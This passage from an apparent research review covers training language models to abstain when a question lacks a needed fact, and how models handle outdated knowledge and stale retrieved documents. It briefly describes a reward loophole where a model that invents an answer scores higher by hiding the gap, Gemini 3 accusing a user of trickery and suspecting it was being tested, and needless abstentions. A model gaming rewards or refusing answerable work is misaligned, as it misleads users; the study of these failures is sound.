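Abstention given detection reaches almost 100%, partly because the format forces the model to stop once it gives a verdict of "unanswerable". The overall abstention rate is more informative. It rose greatly in the distilled model, but in Qwen3-30B it rose less than 7 points over the instruction alone. Qwen3-30B's detection rate was the same as with the instruction alone, so it still missed more than a quarter of the gaps. An early verdict may make some gaps harder to find, since a missing number often becomes apparent only when a model begins the calculation.

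After training, the distilled model's reported accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. These figures seem to cover only the questions each model chose to answer, because one variant scored 89.0% while answering only 76.8% of the questions. The two trained models answered 92.4% and 94.7% of complete questions. If the accuracy figures do exclude unanswered questions, the models correctly answered only about 80% and 88% of all complete questions, a drop of roughly 12 and 9 points rather than 5 and 4.

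Training on incomplete problems does not necessarily make a model worse at difficult mathematics. Qwen3-30B solved 391 of 450 competition problems within eight attempts after plain reinforcement learning, up from 389 before, and the distilled model solved 350, up from 345.

The reward also discourages answering with a formula, because the judge used in training counts a formula with variables as a failure to abstain. Such an answer is useful because the reader may know the missing value. If the pizza has N slices, then 5N/12 − 2 are left, and a reader who knows N can finish the calculation. Tong and colleagues' scheme ranks the same formula above a plain abstention.

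### Penalizing what follows the first mention

Tsvilodub and colleagues leave the format of the trace alone and penalize reasoning that continues after the model mentions a gap. Their reward, called SURE, is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5e, with e = (n − k) / n.

The value of a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. The trace has n sentences, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. If no sentence mentions it, e is 0. The table applies the formula to four possible traces for an unanswerable question.

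| First mention of the gap | End of the trace | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 10 | Sentence 12 | Abstains | 0.92 |
| Sentence 10 | Sentence 40 | Abstains | 0.63 |
| Sentence 10 | Sentence 40 | Invents an answer | 0.13 |
| None | Sentence 40 | Invents an answer | 0.50 |

Stopping promptly gets the highest reward, as intended. The last two rows show a possible side effect, however: a model that invents an answer gets a higher reward if its trace never mentions the gap, so training could remove the one line that would have alerted a reader. The researchers considered a different loophole, in which the model delays first mentioning the gap, and found that models mostly shortened their traces instead.

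They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One depended only on whether the outcome was correct, and the other also penalized length. The table shows averages for the smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises.

| Reward | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
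|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69% | 72% |
| SURE | 77% | 72% |
| Correct outcome only | 85% | 69% |
| Correct outcome and length penalty | 84% | 64% |

Both simpler rewards produced more abstentions than SURE, whose main advantage here is that it preserves accuracy. SURE also shortened traces by 44% across all the tests. However, it takes a lot of compute, because a second model must label the sentences of every practice attempt. Training Phi-4-mini took 356 GPU-hours with SURE and 201 with the length penalty.

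### Learning from one unanswerable problem

Li and Gu, who also worked on Judge-Then-Solve, tried to make the effect of their two-sentence instruction permanent. They used self-distillation, which trains a model (the student) to imitate a fixed copy of itself (the teacher). The teacher has the instruction in its prompt, while the student sees only the question, which in the main experiment was always the payphone problem with the first rate missing.

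At each training step, the student writes 32 attempts. For every token in them, the method compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's, given the same text so far. The loss for one token is

Σᵥ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives an 80% chance to a word that begins an assumption about the rate and 20% to one that begins an abstention, while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%. The loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. If the two agreed, it would be zero. Training averages this loss over each attempt and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it, without needing a correct answer or a label.

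After ten such steps, the researchers tested the student without the instruction on 744 questions from mathematics, history and graduate-level science.

| Model | Method | Unanswerable, handled correctly | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 53.5% | 84.7% |
| | Instruction | 69.6% | 82.6% |
| | One-problem training | 64.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| | Instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
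| | One-problem training | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 47.8% | 92.1% |
| | Instruction | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| | One-problem training | 85.9% | 89.1% |

For the two larger models, the student handled more unanswerable questions correctly than the model given only the instruction. Which version is better depends on how often users' questions lack a needed fact. For Qwen3-4B, the student scored 11.3 points higher on unanswerable questions and 3.2 points lower on answerable ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, the student is better only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. In this test 54% were, which is probably far more than in ordinary use.

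Further experiments on Qwen3-4B support the idea that the missing fact drives the improvement. The same payphone problem produced no gain when the researchers restored its first rate. Five short non-mathematical scenarios, each missing a needed detail, raised correct handling of unanswerable questions to an average of 76.7%. One complete arithmetic problem also raised it, to 60.9%, so a missing fact does not explain every gain. The payphone problem worked better than any other single example in the paper. Two examples from the middle of the researchers' ranking reached about 82%, which may be a more realistic expectation.

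Li and Gu also found that training left the internal signal almost unchanged. A probe fitted to the original Qwen3-4B separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well in the trained model. But the share of recognized gaps where the model answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. This fits the view that training changed how the model responded to a gap more than its ability to find one.

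Models are easy to overtrain. Qwen3-1.7B did best after four training steps and had lost much of its gain by the tenth. With further training, the larger models gradually made more needless abstentions on difficult science questions, where not knowing the answer can resemble missing a premise. The training uses no labels, but choosing when to stop may require them. The method also depends on a teacher that already responds to the instruction, so it can't help with gaps that the teacher misses too.

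### Gaps outside the benchmarks

None of these training experiments used a model with more than about 30 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. The leading commercial models may have had similar training already, in which case the gains could be much smaller. An instruction alone might also work well enough on those models that the extra training isn't worth the needless abstentions it causes.

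Most missing-premise tests remove a number or a piece of context from a short question. In longer work, a model may discover only after several steps that a file is absent or that two instructions conflict. Judging at the start whether the task can be completed would be too early, and a penalty for continuing could stop the model from searching for the missing item. The rewards also treat abstaining as the end of the task, although a user could often supply the fact if asked. *Abstain-R1* (2026) goes further and uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow an abstention with a clarification.

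A check for missing information also can't catch a premise that is present but wrong, such as a departure time from last year's timetable, because a model trained to look for gaps would correctly find none.

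## When the model's own knowledge is out of date

A model can get outdated information from its own weights as well as from a document. Suppose someone asks how old the governor of Pennsylvania was at the end of 2024. The model has to recall who held the office and when that person was born, then calculate the age. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a training cutoff of September 2022, who governed the state in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, but Josh Shapiro had taken over in January 2023. The table shows the age calculation for each man.

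| Step | With the outdated name | With the current name |
|---|---|---|
| Governor in 2024 | Tom Wolf | Josh Shapiro |
| Born | November 1948 | June 1973 |
| Age at the end of 2024 | 2024 − 1948 = 76 | 2024 − 1973 = 51 |

The outdated version contains one false line. Wolf's birth date is correct, the subtraction is correct, and the answer is 25 years too high.

Reasoning could have exposed this error without any new facts. Pennsylvania limits governors to two consecutive four-year terms, and Wolf's second was due to end in January 2023. A model that recalled this could infer that someone else held the office in 2024. Because the election took place after its cutoff, it should abstain from naming his successor.

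### Why the older version is often stronger

Training data span many years, so a model's weights can hold several versions of the same fact. Old pages stay online after a fact changes, and other writers have had more time to copy and discuss them. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) counted how often the titles of medical reviews appear in the open training corpus of the OLMo 2 models. The average count was highest for the earliest reviews and fell almost steadily with later years of publication.

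A model's stated knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends, but the model may best recall a much older version of a fact. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates a model's "effective cutoff" for a source by finding which dated version of the source's text the model predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's training data runs to December 2023, but it best predicted Wikipedia text from May 2019.

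Models are also unreliable sources on their own cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports three dates for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: July 2024 according to OpenAI, an estimate of September 2023 based on questions about dated events, and September 2021 according to the model itself. Facts from after a cutoff can reach a model through its instructions. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the instructions for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025.

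### Outdated conclusions in medicine

Vladika and colleagues studied outdated knowledge using reviews from Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence and updates its conclusions. They used a language model to turn 16,501 reviews into questions, each with a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review concluded that they may help a little.

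Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict 32.0–40.6% of the time. A random guess among the three verdicts would match the outdated one a third of the time. The models' average recall across the three current verdicts was also close to a third, at 30.8–39.3%. They clearly did badly on these questions, but these percentages alone are weak evidence that they had memorized the old conclusions.

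The models' explanations are better evidence. The researchers read a large number of them and found that the most common reason for a wrong verdict was an outdated reference, often to a review many years old. Average scores on the full set were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to 2023.

### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

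A model can give a wrong name because its knowledge is outdated or because it invented the name. Elbadry and colleagues distinguished these errors by using Wikidata, an open database, to list everyone who had held each of 1,342 positions, such as head of government or team coach, or owned a company. They put 3,511 questions about these facts to six models with knowledge cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

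Wrong answers about facts that had changed since the cutoff fell into three groups. An answer was "obsolete-current" if it named the holder at the cutoff, as with Wolf. It was "stale recall" if it named someone who had left before then. For example, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although others had held the job before the model's cutoff. Answers that matched nobody on the list counted as "confabulation", though some of these could reflect gaps in the list.

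The researchers then trained a probe on the models' activations to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. On facts it had not seen in training, the probe scored 0.80–0.93, compared with 0.49–0.56 for methods that look for uncertainty or signs of error. A second probe, which separated stale recall from confabulation, scored 0.89–0.99.

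The probe in the first result learned from examples labeled with later events, and it probably picks up which facts were likely to change, much as Wolf's term limit made a new governor certain. The model still cannot know what happened after its training, so the probe cannot supply the new governor's name.

A system can still use this kind of warning to decide when to search. In a simulation that allowed outside checks on 20% of answers, the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts. Ranking facts by how often that kind of fact changes caught 49%. Much of the benefit is therefore available without access to a model's activations.

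### Holding the new fact and giving the old one

Sometimes the newer fact is in the weights too. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, define this case with two conditions. For a question q,

P(old | q) > P(new | q), and

P(new | q, date) ≫ P(old | q, date),

where "date" is a cue such as "As of 2024". The model favors the old name when asked plainly and the new one when the question includes a date.

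They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder. They discarded the changes for which a model could not produce the new name even with a date, and found this conflict in 4.1–10.3% of the rest. A one-line date prefix recovered the newer name in 61–81% of the conflicts. Copying activations at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one changed the answer in 72–85% of cases.

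These recovery rates apply only to conflicts that the researchers had identified with a date cue. In Llama 3.1 8B, those conflicts made up about 7% of the 8,746 changes, but the model preferred the old name in more than half of the changes. In most cases where it preferred the old name, it therefore did not meet the test for holding the new fact.

Hossain and colleagues could not reliably detect the conflicts automatically, with AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. Elbadry and colleagues' better result is compatible with this because their probe looked for changes after the cutoff, not for two conflicting versions within the weights. Both studies rely on Wikidata, which can be out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that about 75% of its Wikidata questions about headquarters had outdated answers, though neither of the other two studies asked about headquarters.

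For recent commercial models, the best evidence comes from Vietnam, which merged its 63 provinces into 34 on July 1, 2025. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province old addresses are in. At least 20 had information about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question did not mention it, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of addresses. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised that figure to 100% for six of the 20.

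A question that uses an old address could be asking for the old province, so some of these answers may be literal readings rather than errors. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards, the smallest administrative units, using names that remained after the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first, which supports the literal-reading explanation for those two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

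### Carrying an update into later steps

The Vietnamese addresses also form a two-step problem. A model that knows Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province is now part of Ho Chi Minh City should conclude that a commune in the old province is too. GPT-6 named the correct successor for all 29 provinces that had merged into one with a different name, without any mention of the reform. Yet it was among the 14 models that rarely gave the new province for an address, so it knew the first fact but usually did not apply it. The comparison is imperfect, because asking which province another province is in suggests that something has changed.

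Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in knowledge editing, which changes facts directly in a model's weights. MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark, tests edited facts with questions that take two to four steps to answer. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) used 200 MQuAKE cases to test a method that also updates related facts. The method's relative lead over the strongest competing method grew from 6.3% on two-step questions to 15.8% on four-step ones. The score measures only whether the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so it doesn't show that the model would write a correct trace.

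Training a model to use the new fact may work better than inserting it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents each update in a story and trains the model on questions that require combining it with other knowledge. The training substantially improved multi-step answers in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

### When the context is newer than the weights

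A search can supply the new fact, but the model then has to accept text that may contradict what it learned. In a well-known example from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date once it could search.

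Search did not always remove the problem. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War, and it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its displayed reasoning suggested that the search results, dated 2026, came from satire or an alternate reality. In another case, the model's reasoning cited the current date in the prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case in which the model, while editing a nonfiction newsletter, treated the events of 2025 as fiction in its reasoning.

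If the year were 2024, a news report from 2026 would have to be fake, so the inference is valid but its premise about the current year is outdated. A study by Van Adrichem and colleagues suggests why giving a model the date may not fully correct this premise. They measured which year models treated as current in two ways, by asking for the year and by finding when the models switched from past to present or future verbs after "In [year] there". A date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, changed the stated year in 94.6% of tests but the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. They studied small open models, so this is only a possible explanation for Gemini's behavior.

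The user who asked about the Department of War found the final answers nearly always reasonable. The doubts in the trace therefore did not usually determine the answer, and someone reading only the trace would have expected worse answers. However, users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and these cases don't show how often the problem occurs.

In tests, models usually seem to accept newer information. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked six models 1,802 questions linked to events after their cutoffs. Each model answered without a passage, with a passage containing the correct answer, and with the same passage plus an instruction to verify it first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

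| Model | No passage | Correct passage | Correct passage, told to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8 | 71.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3 | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 10.0 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

Telling a model to check the passage made it less accurate in every case, mostly because it abstained more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly without the instruction. The models could check the passage only against their own weights, which mostly lacked the answer.

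When the passage contained a false answer instead of the correct one, the models adopted it 71.6–94.1% of the time, so their high accuracy with a correct passage doesn't mean that they could recognize true information. Most of the questions also tested whether a model would fill a gap in its knowledge, not whether it would give up an outdated belief. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models give up outdated beliefs. When a single document contradicted what its five models knew, four of them followed the document at least 94% of the time, even on facts they knew well.

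A model can flag the contradiction in its reasoning trace without telling the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that contradicted their knowledge, and only about a third of the answers flagged a conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models flagged it more often in their traces than in the explanations they gave users, while Claude did the reverse. The documents were false, so the same pattern may not hold when the document is right and the model is out of date.

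### What reasoning changes

Phan and Nguyen also compared some models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most when the question contained a date. When the question included an "as of" date, reasoning raised the rate at which Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province from 20% to 94%. A related test left the old province out of the address. When its questions had such a date, seven of eight reasoning models never gave the old province alone. With reasoning off, most models gave only the old province for 10–86% of addresses.

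Without a date, reasoning did not remove the bias toward the old map, and it could make the answer worse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province for 51% of addresses with reasoning off and 9% with it on. Part of that drop came from a change in format, since 42% of the answers with reasoning named both provinces, with the old one first. Naming both alerts the reader to the change, but software that reads only the first name would get the wrong province.

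Where the date appears also matters. When today's date was in the system prompt, where many applications put it, 10 of 12 models with reasoning off still gave only the old province for 68–100% of addresses. With reasoning on, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still did this for 70–78% of addresses, though Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first 90% of the time. Offering a tool that returns the date helped little, since five of six models never called it with reasoning off. These comparisons used 80 addresses and mostly single runs, so small differences between models may not be real.

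Reasoning can also lead a model to apply a true premise too widely. The reform changed many ward names but left some the same. When the question mentioned the reform, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on the wards that kept their names fell by 61 points with reasoning on but only 6 with it off. The model wrongly treated these names as changed too.

Knowledge editing can produce the opposite error, in which a model reasons its way to rejecting a new fact. *CRANE* (2026) reports that models trained to reason about images and text reason about the contradiction between an edit and their other knowledge, while standard models accept the edit more passively. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) tests for answers that state the edited fact, then deny it and never return to it. But the edits in that test are deliberately false, so a model that argues against one may be reasoning well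 from everything else it knows. In a reasoning trace, a recent change and a planted falsehood can look the same, because both contradict the older facts in the model's weights.

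## When a retrieved document is out of date

Retrieval can correct outdated knowledge in a model's weights, but it can also replace a correct answer with an outdated one. Suppose that without retrieval, a model correctly answers that the first train after nine leaves Aldham at 9:24, but a search returns last year's timetable, which gives 9:06. The model must then choose between the two times. In tests with real medical and legal guidance, models often abandoned the correct answer.

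### Where age enters a search

Before any search, software splits a collection of documents into passages and stores an embedding of each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This index can hold old and new versions of the same page. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding q and ranks each passage d by cosine similarity,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The formula takes no account of age. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the ranking can't tell them apart.

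The top results then go to the model, which may read only a short snippet of each. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training. Using its own web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page. In one case in August 2026, it was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

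In a second experiment, seven model configurations worked from fixed sets of search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Differences between the questions could explain some of that gap, but a more direct test had a similar result. Gemma 4 31B endorsed an athlete's former club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the relevant page itself, but never when the researchers put the page in the prompt.

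Finally, the model has to choose which text to rely on. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced GPT-5.4's errors on 144 questions about fast-changing facts and reran the failed questions with the necessary pages supplied. In 88.9% of the failures they reviewed, the model still went wrong with those pages in its context. A poor query or a missing page was involved in 27.8%, and some failures fell into both groups.

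### A document's date and the period it covers

A document's date doesn't show how long its contents stay true. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2023 may discuss events from 2020, while one from 2018 may state a fact that remained true until 2022. The paper therefore argues for recording validity for each fact instead of each document.

If a statement holds from day s to day e, its distance from a question about day t can be defined as

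0 if s ≤ t ≤ e, s − t if t < s, and t − e if t > e.

*TimelyRAG* (2026) ranks passages by a distance of this kind and separately records when each document became available. Suppose last year's timetable came out in November 2024 and applied from December 15, 2024 to December 13, 2025. At about 13 months old, it was still correct on its last day and wrong the next, even though its age had barely changed.

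Often nobody knows in advance when a document's advice will lapse, so the document cannot include an end date. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2024 European urology guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan, but the 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer ended.

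### Correct answers overturned by old guidance

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses official, dated sources to study 317 such reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each item has a question, the current answer, the superseded answer and a short document supporting each answer. A well-known legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had led courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

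Their first measure counts only damage done by the document. Let E be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without a document. The researchers then add the outdated document and compute

P = (questions in E that the model now gets wrong) / (questions in E).

The document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation. Some prompts labeled it the "most current" documentation, and some required the model to follow it if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The table gives P for medical questions, about 50 of which are in E for each model.

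| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral label, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" label, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

A model that follows the instruction will give the old answer, so the two lower rows partly measure instruction-following. The first row is better evidence of misplaced trust. Even for that row, the printed prompt templates give the document's year but not today's date, so the model had little to indicate that the document was old. Llama also did worse in medicine than in the other three fields, where it lost 15–17% of its correct answers with a neutral label and no instruction. Qwen lost 29–44% in those three fields.

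Larger models were not consistently better at resisting outdated documents. When told to follow the document, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of those about software. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own and lost 74 of those answers when given outdated documents. It lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 15 in platform policy and 2 of 18 in software. The paper compares prompts with and without the instruction only for the two small models, so it's unclear how much GPT-5.5's losses depended on the instruction.

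When given the current version of the document instead of the outdated one, six open models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. They mostly followed whichever version they received.

The models also did poorly in a separate test, in which the researchers supplied the relevant dates and asked whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 76 of the outdated ones uncertain and only one superseded.

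### Changing only the date

The current and outdated documents in those tests recommended different things, so the results don't isolate the effect of time. For 50 reversals with a clear end date, Ahmed and colleagues therefore changed only the date on which the model had to answer, setting it once before the guidance lapsed and once after. They kept the old document, the question and the two answer options the same.

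Their second measure is

G = R(valid) − R(superseded),

where R is the share of items for which the model chooses the old answer. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. For example, a model that chooses the old answer for 45 of the 50 items while the guidance is valid and for 39 afterwards scores 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
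|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly on 6 and 7 of the 50 items. Once the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, they switched on 47 to 50.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. But those dates often don't provide enough information to infer the rule. If a document is from 2019 and a question is from 2024, a model can't determine from the dates alone whether the guidance changed in between. It has to recall when the guidance changed, and if it can't, the end date is a missing premise. The weak results with dates alone may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge more than a failure of reasoning. The test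 also made models choose between the two answers, so they could not abstain.

### Swapping the date inside the model

To see how the date affects the answer, the researchers copied activations between two prompts that differed only in the date of the question. They ran the model on the prompt in which the guidance was still valid and saved its activations at the date. Then they ran it on the other prompt and replaced its activations at the date with the saved ones. If the model uses the date, this should shift its response toward the old answer.

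The swap changed how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other. The researchers measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, before it converts scores into probabilities. The swap moved this difference by 23.08 in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama 3.1 70B. The same operation at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved it by no more than 0.04.

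This shows that the question's date caused the change, but even with the close control the result is unsurprising, because the swap took place at the very start of the network, where it is almost the same as retyping the date. Retyping the date changed the preference by 23.07 and 7.78, nearly the same amounts as the swap.

Later in the experiment, the researchers followed the effect to the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. They identified some of the attention heads (parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens) that carried the effect there. The same heads helped the models compare ordinary dates and check numbers against a threshold. In one layer of Llama, the selected heads accounted for 39% of the effect in the validity task, 36% in date comparison and 35% in the number task. This suggests that a stated end date lets the model treat validity as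 a simple comparison. The evidence comes from at most 20 items per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers on them.

### Whether reasoning first would help

These experiments provide little evidence about long reasoning traces. Models answered in two or three sentences in the tests of overturned answers, and in two lines in the date test. DeepSeek-R1 was tested only in a comparison without documents, and the paper doesn't report GPT-5.5's reasoning setting.

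Hu and colleagues did vary reasoning effort, on questions that required up-to-date information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No search, lower effort | No search, high effort | Search, lower effort | Search, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.9 | 34.0 | 52.8 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 43.8 | 51.4 |
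| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 49.3 |

Higher effort helped three of these models when they could search. But GPT-5.4 gained 25.7 points with or without search, so its improvement may not come from handling documents better. With search, it processed about four times as much input at high effort, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of reading more.

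When Walters and colleagues held the search results fixed, Gemma 4 31B answered 92.0% of open questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it. But reasoning reduced the model's failure rate from 13.0% to 3.7% when it had to find one outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements. In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026), thinking improved accuracy when facts changed within the context, especially on questions that combined several pieces of evidence.

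The findings are less encouraging when search results are noisy. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful pages, and refined them until several models failed. Supplying search results lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%, and more reasoning did not reliably improve the performance of GPT-5 or OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. Reasoning probably helps most when the context contains enough information to show that something has changed.

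A trace may also be a poor guide to which source the model will trust. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared 71 pairs of explanations in which a model accepted a false document once and rejected it once. These pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same decision. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled both times that Tsutomu Seki was an astronomer, had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it rejected the claim that he was a politician only once. One of the two prompts told the model to rely on its own knowledge, so the decision could change without the recalled facts changing, but those facts still gave a reader little basis for predicting the decision.

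Replacing an outdated document may not correct the model's answer if the model has already written its reasoning trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026), models that continued from a trace based on another version of the evidence repeated the trace's conclusion in 65.6–87.0% of conflicts.

### When the context contains both versions

A search often returns the old and new versions of a document together. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this case using changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Outdated passages lowered scores by at least 20%, even when the current passage was also present. This happened with a prompt that gave today's date and the date each document was last changed, and told the model to prefer the newest information.

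Newer reasoning models seem to cope better. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of Hu and colleagues' questions correctly when it saw only the necessary pages and 64.6% when it also saw outdated ones. Swapping the timestamps of the correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by another 7.3 points, so the model relied heavily on dates. Accuracy fell further, to 55.6%, when the model saw a mix of outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question, such as a page about a United States record when the question asked about the world record. Many of these pages about a different question were newer.

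A model can recognize that a recommendation has changed and still not fully update its answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old medical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. Across 1,709 revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the change in 98.0% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B recognized it in 90.8% and fully incorporated it in 58.5%. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses kept outdated content, so most of its shortfall came from other faults, such as leaving out which patients the new advice covers.

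### Ranking newer documents higher

One remedy is to include age in the ranking. Ahmed and colleagues took the four passages most similar to the question and scored each as

s = 0.5 cos(q, d) + 0.5r + 0.1I.

Here r runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and I is 1 if the text explicitly states that it replaces earlier guidance and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the index covers 2016 to 2026 and contains a 30-day policy from 2021 and a 60-day policy from 2026, both with a similarity of 0.80. The old policy scores 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the new one scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, so the new one ranks higher. But a rule from 2016 with the same similarity would score only 0.40, even if it is still in force. A less relevant notice from 2026, with a similarity of 0.60, would score 0.80 and rank above it.

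With accurate dates, this ranking lowered the rate of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points.

| Questions | Model | Wrong, ranked by similarity | Wrong, age included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

More than half the answers were still wrong. The paper calls these rates poisoning, but they match shares of all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those the model could not answer on its own, so they are not comparable with P. Without dates, the change ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 1.1. With incorrect dates, the ranking never selected the current document.

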